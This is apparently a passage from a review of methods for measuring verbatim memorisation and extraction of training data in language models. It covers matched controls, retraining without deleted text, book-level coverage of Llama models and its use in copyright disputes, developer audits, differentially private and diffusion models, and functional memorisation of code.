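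The test's accuracy depends on its controls, which must resemble the tested passages in source, format, length and anything else that affects the score, and must be absent from the training data. If the controls are harder to predict than the tested passages, as when news reports serve as controls for software licences, the threshold is too low and the rate of false claims exceeds 5%. If some controls were in the training data, their high scores raise the threshold and the test misses memorised text.

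A publication date after the end of training is not enough to rule out the second mistake, because new pages quote old ones. Cooper and colleagues count a passage as unseen only if the training data contains no near-copy of it. Some texts have no good controls. For example, there will be no new Sherlock Holmes stories by Arthur Conan Doyle, so a tester would have to use other mysteries and state that the match is loose.

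### OLMo 2 on older and newer Wikipedia articles

The Wikipedia comparison that supported the choice of 50-token suffixes was an application of this method, with 5,000 passages from entries dated 2024 as the controls. OLMo 2 32B gave these results under greedy decoding:

| Suffix length | Training passages reproduced | False-positive floor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% | 5.70 points |
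| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% | 0.70 points |

Greedy decoding either reproduces a passage or does not, so each passage scores 1 or 0. Any passage that scores 1 has the lowest possible p-value, the floor. With 50-token suffixes, the model reproduced one of the 5,000 controls, so the floor is (1 + 1) / (5,000 + 1), or 0.04%.

The last column is what Cooper and colleagues call the calibrated memorisation rate:

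calibrated rate = share of training passages above the threshold − false-positive rate at that threshold

If the controls are well matched, this is a lower bound on how much of the text the model has memorised. It corrects the total but doesn't identify which reproduced passages the model predicted rather than recalled.

The two rows have different false-positive rates, 1.84% and 0.04%, so the higher result for short suffixes doesn't establish that they uncover far more memorisation. A fair comparison needs a graded score. Cooper et al. used the probability that the model writes the suffix in one random attempt, sampling from its 40 most probable tokens at each step. They set each threshold to give a false-positive rate of about 0.1%.

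| Suffix length | Threshold | Calibrated rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 0.95 | 1.06% |
| 50 tokens | 0.0000089 | 2.64% |

Longer suffixes provide more evidence of memorisation, even though the model reproduces fewer of them. Many unseen 10-token continuations are easy to guess, so a 10-token suffix is evidence of memorisation only if the model gives it a probability close to 1. Unseen 50-token continuations are so improbable that even a probability of one in 100,000 stands out. With single-token suffixes, greedy decoding was right for 65% of the training passages and 58% of the controls.

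The graded score also detects more memorised text than greedy decoding does, 2.64% against 0.70%, though at a slightly higher false-positive rate. Much of this text would rarely appear in practice. A model would need about 336,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of producing a suffix at the threshold. Cooper and colleagues therefore propose to call a passage extractable only if it passes the test and the model can be expected to produce it within a realistic number of attempts. They suggest 100,000 as an illustration.

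A few bad controls can greatly distort the result. A thorough check found that 12 of the 5,000 controls contained text from before 2024. At the strictest setting, where the highest-scoring control sets the threshold, removing those 12 raised the calibrated rate from 0.44% to 3.06%.

Cooper et al. also used the cleaned controls to compare three sizes of OLMo 2, this time sampling tokens from the whole vocabulary. The table gives calibrated rates for 50-token suffixes.

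| Chosen false-positive rate | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.74% | 3.68% | 3.70% |
| 1% | 7.62% | 9.08% | 11.38% |
| 10% | 15.78% | 19.82% | 23.22% |

Each model has its own threshold, which is higher for models that predict unseen text better. The calibrated rate still rises with model size. This comparison answers the sceptic better than the GPT-2 baseline does, because it accounts for each model's predictive skill. But it covers only one family of models and one kind of text, and at 0.1% the difference between the two larger models is well within the margin of error.

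### Deleting a passage and training again

The most direct way to test whether a model can complete a passage only because it trained on it is to remove the passage and retrain the model. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, did this with models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. They gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and recorded where it wrote the next 25 exactly. This identified 151,598 memorised sequences for the 1.6-billion-parameter model. They deleted those sequences from the data, trained a new model from scratch and repeated the test.

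The new model still completed 40% of the deleted sequences. Liu et al. then tried stricter filters, which removed any stretch of training text that shared a shorter run of tokens with a memorised sequence.

| Length of shared run that triggers removal | Training data kept | Deleted sequences still completed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens (exact copies only) | 99.95% | 40.1% |
| 20 tokens | 99.4% | 8.0% |
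| 10 tokens | 98.4% | 2.6% |
| 5 tokens | 69.1% | 1.1% |

The completions that remained after exact removal included the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution, gardening entries and citations of online study guides. After the stricter five-token removal, they were mostly patterns, such as the alphabet, a times table or a list of American states in alphabetical order.

In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues showed that someone could exploit the gap. They took recent texts of about 250 tokens, which the models could not have seen, and made up to 2,000 damaged versions of each. In one variant, they replaced about half the tokens with random ones, at different positions each time. After brief further training on these versions, even a model with 500 million parameters completed the original word for word. Searching the training data for runs of tokens shared with the original would have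 turned up nothing suspicious.

The capacity experiments by Morris and colleagues support a similar conclusion. Their models trained on very large deduplicated data sets did no better on training passages than on unseen ones. Together, the two studies give good reason to think that a correct completion does not prove the passage was in the training data.

Cooper and colleagues reply that neither team removed near-copies of training text from the sequences it treated as unseen. If a model was trained on a hundred pages containing the Sixth Amendment with slightly different punctuation, completing the amendment counts as recall.

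This reply accounts for most of the 40%, and Liu et al. supply much of the evidence for it. They searched the training data for text close to a few randomly chosen survivors and found near-copies every time. They report no case of what they call creative generalisation, and they blame definitions of membership that rely on shared runs of tokens. The reply is weaker for the last 1%, because a filter that deletes every shared run of five tokens also removes most near-copies. Those completions seem to be prediction, but matched controls would also show successes of this kind.

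The result from Morris et al. is harder to dismiss because they already made the comparison with unseen text that Cooper et al. recommend. Near-copies among the unseen passages could have hidden some memorisation. But small models trained on a lot of unrepeated text may also have retained almost nothing that a prompt could extract. Either way, a null result for those models does not refute the clear difference that Cooper et al. found in OLMo 2.

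Publishers and privacy regulators can treat a long verbatim completion as good evidence that the model learned from that text or something very close to it, but the experiments with deleted text show that it does not establish that a particular file was in the data. Removing that file and completely retraining the model may not stop it from writing the file's contents.

### Recitation, reconstruction and recollection

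If prediction mostly yields patterns, a researcher could try to identify those passages from the text alone. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* sorts the memorised sequences of the Pythia models into three categories with simple rules:

- **Recitation:** the sequence has at least six duplicates in the training data.
- **Reconstruction:** it follows a template, either repeating a short string or counting upwards.
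- **Recollection:** it does neither.

The number six is based on a measured difference in the model's perplexity between sequences it has memorised and those it has not. The difference is large for rare sequences, peaks at six duplicates, and almost vanishes for heavily repeated text.

Reconstruction is the category in which a model could succeed without having seen the passage. This category barely grew between the smallest Pythia model and the largest, which suggests that even a small model can continue a simple pattern nearly as well as a large one. This fits the GPT-2 baseline, which succeeded mainly on patterns and did not succeed more often as size increased. Most of the growth in memorisation must therefore come from text that no simple pattern explains.

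The categories also helped predict which sequences Pythia had memorised. A statistical model that treated the three kinds of text separately made better predictions than either a model that combined them or one that used a three-way division chosen automatically from the data. But the grouping is not settled, and *Guess or Recall?* (2025) tests many alternatives, some with a separate class for guesses.

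The rules recognise only two sorts of template, so plenty of predictable text falls outside reconstruction. Much of the recollected code, for example, follows more complicated patterns. Recollected prose often consists of legal or religious passages, which should appear many times in the training data. The researchers suspect that the model has learned slightly different translations or numberings of the same text, which an exact count of duplicates would miss. Recollection therefore covers whatever the other two rules leave over, and a passage in it may still be a prediction or have dozens of near-copies.

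### Suffixes that are likely after any prefix

*A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* replaces sorting rules with a calculation on the model's own probabilities. A model may complete "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe" because it is a common placeholder name, even if that exact sentence was in the training data. The proposed score therefore compares the probability of the suffix s after its own prefix p with its average probability after other prefixes. A passage counts as memorised if it meets two conditions:

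P(s | p) > m  and  P(s | p) / P(s) > n

The tester chooses the limits m and n. To estimate P(s), the tester draws prefixes at random from the training data and averages the probability of s after each one.

Suppose a model gives "United States of America" a probability of 0.6 after one sentence opening and an average of 0.0002 after random ones, a ratio of 3,000. A rare word such as "Starlicide" might have the same probability of 0.6 after its own prefix but one in a billion elsewhere, a ratio of 600 million. A threshold between these ratios would classify "Starlicide" as memorised and "United States of America" as just a common phrase.

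This score is easier to compute than counterfactual memorisation, which compares models trained with and without a passage and so requires many extra training runs. The score needs only the finished model and a sample of prefixes. To check whether the two measures agree, the researchers trained small GPT-2 models on Wikipedia text and retrained one without each of 50 chosen passages. The correlation was an encouraging 0.71, but with only 50 passages the true value could plausibly lie anywhere between about 0.54 and 0.83.

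For the largest Llama and OPT models tested, the score rejected 55% to 90% of the sequences that a test of P(s | p) alone would have labelled memorised. It also rejected around 40% of the sequences from a public extraction contest, although each occurs only once in the training data. These shares depend on the limit n, and they do not mean that most extracted text is prediction. In the Wikipedia experiment with OLMo 2, false positives could explain only about 5% of the successes with 50-token suffixes.

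The two methods differ so much because they measure different things. The prior-aware score detects suffixes that are common in general, but not those that are easy to work out from the prefix. The continuation "44, 45, 46" is very likely after "41, 42, 43" but very unlikely after a random prefix, so the ratio is huge and the sequence is counted as memorised. Conversely, a licence sentence that the model has memorised may get a low ratio because many different prefixes lead to it. Matched controls would handle the counting sequence correctly if they included similar sequences.

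The estimate of P(s) can also be far too low for rare suffixes, which makes the ratio far too high. For example, if only one prefix in a million leads to a suffix, a sample of 10,000 prefixes will usually contain no such prefix.

### Prompts shorter than the text they produce

Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, proposed a criterion that does not need the original prefix at all. A program searches for any string of tokens, however meaningless, that makes the model write the target text. The measure is

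compression ratio = tokens in the target / tokens in the shortest prompt found

Under this criterion, a text counts as memorised if the ratio is above 1. The prompt is then shorter than the text it produces, so the rest of the information must have come from the model.

A search this flexible might be able to make a model write anything. To check, Schwarzschild and colleagues ran it on 100 random strings of tokens and on sentences from news articles published after training had ended. The search never found a prompt shorter than the target. But they ran these checks only on Pythia models, and their main results came from other models. Those results also included famous quotations, and neither random tokens nor news sentences are good controls for short, catchy sayings.

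Cooper and colleagues tried a closer match using Llama 2 13B. They found a 14-token prompt that produced the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky's 17-token line "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take", a ratio of 1.21. They then found a 22-token prompt, a ratio of 1.05, for a 23-token remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made during the 2026 NBA Finals, long after the model's training had ended. The criterion therefore counted a sentence the model could not have seen as memorised.

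The counterexample is weaker than it seems because Cooper et al. changed the condition for success. The original definition requires the model to write the target exactly under greedy decoding, but when Cooper et al. ran the released code, 11 of the prompts it marked as successful failed this test. They instead accepted any prompt that gave the target's tokens a geometric mean probability of at least 0.9. At that minimum, the model would write all 23 tokens of Brunson's remark in only 0.9²³, or about 9%, of random attempts. The example therefore shows that a relaxed version of the criterion can produce a false positive, but not how often the original would.

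It also exposed a flaw that does not depend on the change. The search can put the target's words into the prompt. The prompt for Brunson's remark contained several of them, including "worst" and "scenario", while the Gretzky prompt contained none. Cooper and colleagues suggest adding a penalty to the prompt's length for each word it shares with the target, though they have not tested this. Brunson's remark passed by a single token, so a total penalty of one token would disqualify it.

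## Measuring recall of whole books

An extraction rate is an average over many texts, so it is little help in determining whether a model has memorised a particular book. In 2025, *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, by Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, adapted the prefix test to measure one book at a time. It found that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised almost all of George Orwell's *1984*, but only about 0.6% of the passages in Books3, the collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that Meta used in training.

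### Sliding a window through the text

Each test still uses a passage of 100 tokens, with the first 50 as the prefix and the last 50 as the suffix. The team starts a new passage, or window, every ten characters from the beginning of the book to the end. *The Great Gatsby* has 270,870 characters, which gives about 27,000 windows.

The windows overlap because outsiders rarely know how a developer cut a book into token sequences for training, and because a model may complete a sentence from one starting point but not from another a few words away. When windows start ten characters apart, almost every character falls in a dozen or more suffixes.

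Each window then gets an extraction probability, the chance that one random attempt produces its suffix. The team counted a suffix as extracted if this probability was at least 0.1%. That is a demanding standard for 50 tokens, because the correct tokens need an average (geometric mean) probability of about 87%.

The result for the book is its coverage:

coverage = characters in at least one extracted suffix / characters in the book

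Suppose a text has 100 characters. Each prefix is 20 characters long, each suffix is 30, and the window moves 10 characters at a time. The probabilities below are invented.

| Window | Characters in the suffix | Extraction probability | Extracted at 0.1%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21–50 | 0.002% | No |
| 2 | 31–60 | 0.4% | Yes |
| 3 | 41–70 | 30% | Yes |
| 4 | 51–80 | 0.06% | No |
| 5 | 61–90 | 2% | Yes |
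| 6 | 71–100 | 0.00001% | No |

The three extracted suffixes together cover characters 31 to 90, so coverage is 60%. Window 4 fails, but its characters still count because neighbouring suffixes contain them. With a threshold of 1%, window 2 also fails and coverage falls to 50%. With a threshold of 10%, only window 3 passes and coverage is 30%.

Only half of the windows pass at 0.1%, although coverage is 60%. A book's coverage therefore cannot be compared with an extraction rate from separate passages, where each piece of text is tested only once.

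Full coverage would mean that the model can supply every part of the book in pieces when given the true preceding text each time, but not necessarily that it can write the book from beginning to end.

### Two hundred books, fourteen models

The team tested 14 models with downloadable weights on 200 books from Books3. They drew 100 at random and chose the other 100, which included popular titles, obscure ones and works by authors who were suing Meta. They expected some popular books to be more heavily memorised, so the sample can't show what share of all Books3 titles a model has memorised.

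Most models had memorised little or nothing of most books. Llama 3.1 70B had high coverage on more books than any other model, but even its coverage was below 2% for most of the 200 books. It was above 10% for many others.

The first Harry Potter novel was the extreme case, with coverage of about 96.3% at the 0.1% threshold. The table compares its coverage at higher thresholds with that of *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors suing Meta. Both books were in the training data of all three models.

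| Model and book | Coverage at 1% | Coverage at 10% | Coverage at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B, *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B, *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B, *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B, *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

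At the 50% threshold, Pythia 12B covers slightly more of *Sandman Slim* than Llama 3.1 70B, although Pythia is about a sixth of the size. Both amounts are tiny, but the trend with model size is an average and doesn't have to hold for every book.

Models of similar size also differ in which books they memorise. Llama 3.1 70B covered 49.1% of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*, while DeepSeek's 67-billion-parameter model covered 3.9% and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B covered 5.8%. Newer Llama models typically memorised more of particular books than older ones of similar size.

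Short prompts can also cause low coverage. Llama 3.1 70B covered about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* with 50-token prefixes and nearly 80% with 800-token prefixes.

After finding high figures for *Harry Potter*, the team tested whether Llama 3.1 70B could write the novel continuously. They gave the model a fragment of the opening line, then repeatedly used its own output as the next prompt, with beam search choosing the words. The result was a near-exact copy of the 304-page book. It scored 0.992 on a word-by-word comparison, where 1 is a perfect match, and most of the differences were in formatting and spelling.

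Lemley and Cooper describe the same attempt with *Sandman Slim*. The output named the right characters, including ones absent from the prompt, but its story and wording differed from the book's. The model had learned something about the book without memorising its text.

### Comparing a book with its author's later work

The 0.1% (10⁻³) threshold was deliberately cautious. To check it, the 2025 team ran the same procedure on novels published after Llama 3.1's training had ended. In Emily Henry's *Great Big Beautiful Life*, excluding the copyright notice and popular quotations, no suffix reached a probability of 10⁻¹⁵. The threshold must therefore miss a lot of memorised text.

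In 2026 Cooper and colleagues used such books to set the threshold itself. They paired each of four books from Llama 3.1's training data with a later book by the same author, and scored every window of both. They then rounded the later book's highest score up to the next power of ten and used that as the threshold for the earlier book. The table gives the results for the 70-billion-parameter model.

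| Book in the training data | Later book | Threshold | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dan Brown, *The Da Vinci Code* | *The Secret of Secrets* | 10⁻²¹ | 68.5% |
| Suzanne Collins, *The Hunger Games* | *Sunrise on the Reaping* | 10⁻²⁷ | 53.3% |
| Ta-Nehisi Coates, *We Were Eight Years in Power* | *The Message* | 10⁻²⁴ | 31.3% |
| Joseph Finder, *Killer Instinct* | *The Oligarch's Daughter* | 10⁻²⁴ | Effectively none |

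Only one window in *Killer Instinct* scored above the threshold. The scores for the rest of the book looked like those for a thriller the model had never processed.

A single famous line quoted in one of the later books could have pushed the threshold close to 1. *Sunrise on the Reaping*, for example, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven" and also quotes *The Hunger Games*. Before setting the threshold, Cooper and colleagues traced the highest-scoring passages in the later books with the help of an AI model, checked each one by hand, and removed only those that came from older sources. They did not do this for the books from the training data, so coverage still includes any quotations in those.

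The team scored every window, so the coverage figures have no sampling error. However, unlike the conformal test on Wikipedia passages, this method has no certified false-positive rate. The threshold depends on one passage in one control book, and another book by the same author might have produced a higher or lower threshold.

Cooper and colleagues therefore also report coverage at thresholds 100,000 times higher. Coverage falls to 55.6% for *The Da Vinci Code*, 46.4% for *The Hunger Games* and 28.4% for *We Were Eight Years in Power*. The higher threshold for *The Da Vinci Code* is 10⁻¹⁶, which only one passage in Henry's novel reached, and only with prefixes of 200 tokens or more. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that Llama 3.1 70B has memorised over half of *The Da Vinci Code*, though the exact percentage is uncertain.

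### Memorised but out of reach

A suffix with a probability of 10⁻²¹ may be memorised, but nobody will ever see the model produce it by chance. If a suffix has probability p on each attempt, the chance that it appears at least once in n independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For small p, reaching a 95% chance takes about 3/p attempts.

| Probability per attempt | Attempts for a 95% chance |
|---|---|
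| 50% | 5 |
| 0.1% | About 3,000 |
| 0.003% | About 100,000 |
| 10⁻²¹ | About 3 × 10²¹ |

At a thousand attempts per second, the last of these would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Cooper and colleagues therefore included a query budget in their revised definition of extractable memorisation. A passage must score above the threshold and also have a stated chance, such as 95%, of appearing within a set number of attempts. With their illustrative budget of 100,000 attempts, 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* qualifies, and another 56% is memorised but not practically extractable. Allowing up to five token edits raises the extractable share to 18.7%.

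The budget of 100,000 attempts applies to each passage separately, and each attempt starts from the 50 tokens that precede the passage in the book. To extract an eighth of the novel, someone would need 100,000 attempts for each of a large number of passages, plus a copy of the book to supply the prompts and recognise the right answers.

Counting random attempts can make a passage look harder to extract than it is. For each prefix, a beam search that used about as much compute as 20 random samples returned 800 candidate continuations. These candidates included the exact text of 10.4% of *The Da Vinci Code*, including passages covering 1.8% of the book that random sampling would probably not have produced in 100,000 attempts. The top-ranked candidates alone covered 6.1%, which is a better guide to what someone without the book could identify. The revised definition allows for methods like beam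 search by accepting any procedure that uses comparable compute.

All these measurements use models whose weights anyone can download, but Lemley and Cooper note that Ahmed and colleagues (2026) have also recovered book text from deployed commercial models.

### Use in copyright disputes

The distinction between memorised and extractable text matters to the dispute over whether a model can itself be a copy. In *GEMA v. OpenAI* (11 November 2025), the Regional Court Munich I based its ruling on the finding that song lyrics were "reproducibly contained" in the models. The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on infrastructure in Germany. OpenAI appealed in early December, according to the law firm MME (2026), and the case could reach the Court of Justice of the European Union.

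Measurements of single books support the claim that a particular model contains a particular book. This claim is narrower than the one American courts have rejected, that a model is a derivative work of everything it trained on. Lemley and Cooper, who both worked on the measurements, use them to support the narrower claim in the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal* (November 2026).

They think a court would probably find a copy of the first Harry Potter novel in Llama 3.1 70B, because a short prompt produces the book every time. They think the model contains no copy of *Sandman Slim* in any meaningful legal sense. When a passage appears only once in thousands of attempts, they compare what the model stores to a set of ingredients and tentatively conclude that it is probably not a copy either.

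On this view, 12.3% is much closer to the legally relevant figure for *The Da Vinci Code* than 68.5%. But neither percentage is enough to decide a case. Copying a small part of a book can infringe, so low coverage is not a defence if the extracted passages are original and substantial enough. Conversely, coverage includes text that the book's author does not own, such as copyright notices and quotations from other writers. Which passages count as easy to extract also depends on the method, since beam search can often produce in one attempt a passage that random sampling produces once in a thousand attempts.

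If a court found that the model is a copy, the consequences would be most serious for developers who publish their weights, because every download could count as another copy of the book. Statutory damages in the United States can reach $150,000 per infringed work. Developers could still argue fair use, which American courts have so far accepted for training language models, though Cooper, Lemley and colleagues think the argument may be harder to make when the model itself is the product.

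The same measurements also make class actions harder to bring. Authors generally have to show that their claims involve the same factual questions and the same kind of injury, but memorisation varied even among the books of a single plaintiff, Ta-Nehisi Coates. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues argue that each claim about memorisation would need its own test of a specific book on a specific model.

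## Reuse in developers' reports and for other kinds of model

Several developers run the prefix test on their own unpublished training data and report the result when they release a model. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's report on one generation of its main models, cites eight earlier reports that include such a test, the oldest of which is a 2022 report on a model called PaLM.

Google's audits keep the ICLR paper's 50-token suffix and exact-match rule, and usually fix the prefix at 50 tokens too. They add a second score for near-verbatim matches, where the output is within 10% of the true suffix in edit distance. For 50 tokens, that allows up to five insertions, deletions or replacements. The licence passage that GPT-J failed to match exactly because of an extra pair of slashes would probably count as a near-verbatim match.

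The samples differ more. Mesnard, Hardin and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma*, took 10,000 documents from each source of training text and prompted with the first 50 tokens of each. *Gemma 2* (2024) used a uniform sample of all the training data, and *VaultGemma* used about a million passages spread across sources. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta chose passages by how often they occur, then weighted the results by how common such passages are.

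| Model | Sample | Prefix and suffix | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 10,000 documents per source | 50 and 50 tokens | Chart; similar to PaLM overall |
| Llama 3 405B | By frequency, then reweighted | Based on sequences of n tokens | 1.13% for n = 50; 3.91% for n = 1,000 |
| Gemma 2 | Uniform | 50 and 50 tokens | Below 0.1% exact |
| Gemini 2.5 | Over 700,000 documents | 50 and 50 tokens | Chart; far below earlier Google models |
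| VaultGemma | About 1 million passages | 50 and 50 tokens | None detected, exact or near-verbatim |

### Which numbers can be compared

Comparisons are safest between models in the same Google chart, because the text lengths and scoring rules match. Within these charts, newer models have clearly lower reproduction rates than older ones. But the charts use a logarithmic scale and give no exact rates, so readers can only estimate the size of the drop.

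Each model must also be tested on a sample of its own training data. PaLM 2's developers had compared it with PaLM on text that both models had trained on. Mesnard and colleagues used the same method for Gemma and found a much lower rate than PaLM's, because Gemma's training data overlapped so little with that of the PaLM models. Across each model's whole training set, the rates were similar.

The mix of sources also affects the measured rate, since Gemma 2 memorised more from code, wikis and scientific text. A developer that draws equal numbers of passages from each source has to reweight the results to estimate a total, just as it would with equal numbers from each band of repetition.

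Meta counted any output that included the true continuation, and Llama 3 405B is 15 times the size of the largest Gemma 2, so the table does not show that Llama 3 405B memorised over ten times as large a share of its data as Gemma 2.

Even with the same prompts, the rate depends on what the tester counts. When Barmina and colleagues tested Comma, 2.15% of outputs contained the true next 50 tokens, but 3.1% of prefixes produced them in at least one of ten outputs. Rates measured with greedy decoding can understate the risk further. *The Files are in the Computer* (2024) cites a rate of 1.3% for Pythia 2.8B on Enron emails under greedy decoding, against a worst case of 9.04% with random sampling.

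Near-verbatim scoring has become more important. It found about 1.5 times as much memorised text as exact matching in the first Gemma models, but 14 times as much in Gemini 1.5. *Gemini 2.5* describes near-copies as a less severe form of memorisation. Their wording is less exact, but a copy with five of its 50 tokens changed can still contain an intact name and telephone number.

Google also ran a detector for personal information over the memorised outputs and found none in those from Gemini 2.5. The detector tends to flag too much, which makes this result more convincing. But a low extraction rate leaves few outputs to check. If the rate were 0.01%, 700,000 documents would yield about 70 memorised outputs. Even if the detector found nothing in those 70, the true share of memorised outputs containing personal information could be as high as about 4%. Nasr and colleagues showed in 2023 that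 deployed chat models can also output training text.

Google says in footnotes to both *Gemma 2* and *VaultGemma* that its use of "memorization" does not imply that the model contains its training data. The Munich court ruled against OpenAI on a closely related question.

### None in one sample, 7.6% in another

The choice of sample can greatly affect the result, as it can for VaultGemma, the model trained with differential privacy. If the million or so passages Google used are representative, VaultGemma probably reproduces no more than three in every million passages of its training text.

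Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, also tested VaultGemma on 14,460 passages from a public benchmark based on the Pile, again with prefixes and suffixes of 50 tokens. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B and 10.7% for Llama 3.2 1B.

The benchmark deliberately uses passages that are relatively easy to extract. Diwan and colleagues report that each passage occurs at least five times in the Pile, its prefix has only one continuation there, and a language model can produce the suffix from some prefix. Differential privacy also protects repeated text least, because VaultGemma's guarantee applies to each 1,024-token training sequence separately, even when two sequences are identical. Leaving aside the small allowance δ, one sequence can change the probability of any training outcome by a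 factor of at most e², or about 7. For five copies, the limit rises to e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

The two results are therefore compatible, but it is unclear how much of the 7.6% is recall. Diwan and colleagues could not check whether the passages were in VaultGemma's training data, and they did not test matched controls. VaultGemma's lower rate is consistent with a benefit from private training, but VaultGemma is also a weaker model than the others and may have predicted fewer of the suffixes for that reason.

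### Filling gaps instead of continuing text

In tests by Carlini and colleagues, the 3-billion-parameter T5 filled every gap in 3.5% of passages that appeared 100 times in its training data. GPT-Neo 2.7B, given 150-token prompts, reproduced 53.6% of the passages that appeared 100 times in its own training data.

This fifteenfold difference does not mean that T5 memorised one-fifteenth as much, because its test was easier in some ways. In a 200-token passage, T5 had to supply 30 tokens instead of 50, and it could usually use the text on both sides of a gap.

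But T5 was also trained to predict each token fewer times. Each time a left-to-right model processes a passage, it learns to predict every token, whereas T5 learns to predict only the 15% that are missing. After 100 copies with different gaps, T5 has been trained to predict each token about 15 times, compared with 100 for GPT-Neo. Carlini et al. also tried only one set of gaps per passage, so T5 might have succeeded with another set. The two models had different training data as well.

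von Arx and Dieudonné made a better-controlled comparison by training two models on the same book excerpts. One learned to write from left to right, while the other also learned to fill in the middle of a text. When given only a prefix, the left-to-right model had an extraction probability of at least 0.1% for 3,279 continuations of 32 tokens. The other model reached that level for 2,230, about a third fewer. It gave some probability to more of the true continuations, but a few improbable tokens were enough to push a whole continuation below the threshold. The training task therefore affects recall from a prefix, though by much less than the T5 result might suggest.

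### Diffusion language models

A diffusion language model starts with a text in which mask tokens hide some positions. It predicts the hidden tokens, keeps some of its predictions, and repeats until no masks remain. In *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) adapted the extraction test by replacing the prefix with any set of known tokens. A passage counts as extractable under a given mask if the model restores all the hidden tokens within n attempts with probability at least p. Hiding the last 50 of 100 tokens gives the usual prefix test.

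The probability of success in one attempt is the product, over all hidden tokens, of

Pr(true token | tokens known before the step that fills it in)

Since the model can fill the gaps in different orders, Luo and colleagues average this probability over many attempts.

The number of steps matters because the model cannot use one token to predict another that it fills in at the same step. Suppose a model must complete "The café closes at" with "noon today". If it fills in both words in one step, giving each a probability of 0.6, it gets both right with probability 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36. If it uses two steps, filling in "noon" first might raise the probability of "today" to 0.95, so the chance of getting both right would be 0.6 × 0.95, or 0.57.

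Luo et al. prove that splitting the same sequence of predictions into smaller steps never lowers the chance of exact recovery if extra correct context never makes a true token less likely. That assumption is plausible but need not hold for every passage. In their experiments, recovery generally rose with the number of steps, though they tested only 200 cases in which the model already had a reasonable chance of success.

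They also trained a diffusion model and a left-to-right model, each with 1.1 billion parameters, on the same data. They then further trained both models and LLaDA, an existing diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, on Enron emails. In each test, they gave a model the 100 tokens before an email address or telephone number. The table shows how many of 3,000 addresses and 3,000 numbers each model had at least a 50% chance of producing within 10,000 attempts.

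| Model | Steps | Email addresses | Telephone numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right, 1.1B | One per token | 213 | 5 |
| Diffusion, 1.1B | One | 0 | 0 |
| Diffusion, 1.1B | One per token | 16 | 0 |
| LLaDA 8B | One | 9 | 7 |
| LLaDA 8B | One per token | 179 | 23 |

The diffusion model revealed far less than the left-to-right model of the same size. This is good evidence that it leaks less when prompted with a prefix, but weaker evidence that it memorised less overall, because prefixes suit a model trained to write from left to right, while a diffusion model learns by filling randomly scattered gaps. Luo and colleagues' definition would allow a comparison with other masks, but they did not make one on the email data.

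To check that they were measuring memorisation, they compared Enron emails with spam that the models had not trained on. The models restored the Enron text more easily, but spam is an imperfect control for office correspondence, so some of the difference may come from the type of email.

### Code that behaves the same but looks different

Chen and colleagues found with StarCoder that program code is easy to memorise. In *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) used whole functions, which are a harder test than short suffixes, and measured copying of both their text and their behaviour.

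They tested four models on functions of 10 to 50 lines that another language model had selected because they contained logic an owner might want to protect. Each prompt contained up to 250 tokens of the preceding code and the function's opening line, which gives its name and inputs. As a control, they gave the same prompt to a snapshot of the model taken before it had trained on that batch of code. A function counted as memorised only if the later model reproduced it and the snapshot did not.

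A completion counted as nearly verbatim if it scored at least 0.75 on BLEU, which measures shared runs of up to four tokens on a scale from 0 to 1. Between 0.3% and 1.0% of functions qualified. The control made a large difference. In one set of Python functions, OLMo 3 32B completed 1.6% nearly verbatim, but the earlier snapshot already completed 1.2%.

String matching misses cases where a model renames variables, reorders steps or uses another method to get the same results. Meeus and colleagues therefore had an AI coding agent run the original function and the model's version on about ten different inputs. The two versions counted as equivalent if at least 80% of their results matched, including any errors and changes to files. In one case, the training function contained fixed values for particular cities. OLMo 3 reproduced its behaviour on 80% of inputs in restructured code with a BLEU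 score of only 0.26, while the earlier snapshot matched it on none.

Across the four models, 0.3% to 3.4% of functions were copied in this way without a near-verbatim match. Text comparison missed 92.2% of the functions that OLMo 3 32B had memorised by behaviour. Of the functions that text comparison flagged, 66.9% did not behave like the original, because a single wrong condition can change the result of otherwise identical code. An audit of proprietary code therefore needs both tests.

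It is harder to tell whether matching behaviour comes from copying. The later snapshot had trained on more than the tested functions, so it may have become better at programming in general. The Python functions that OLMo 3 32B matched only in behaviour had an average of 83 near-duplicates in meaning in its training data, compared with 14 for functions it matched in neither text nor behaviour. Meeus and colleagues take this as a reason to remove such duplicates before training. But logic that appears in dozens of variants is less likely to be one company's secret, so the rate of functional memorisation probably overstates how much protected logic the models revealed.

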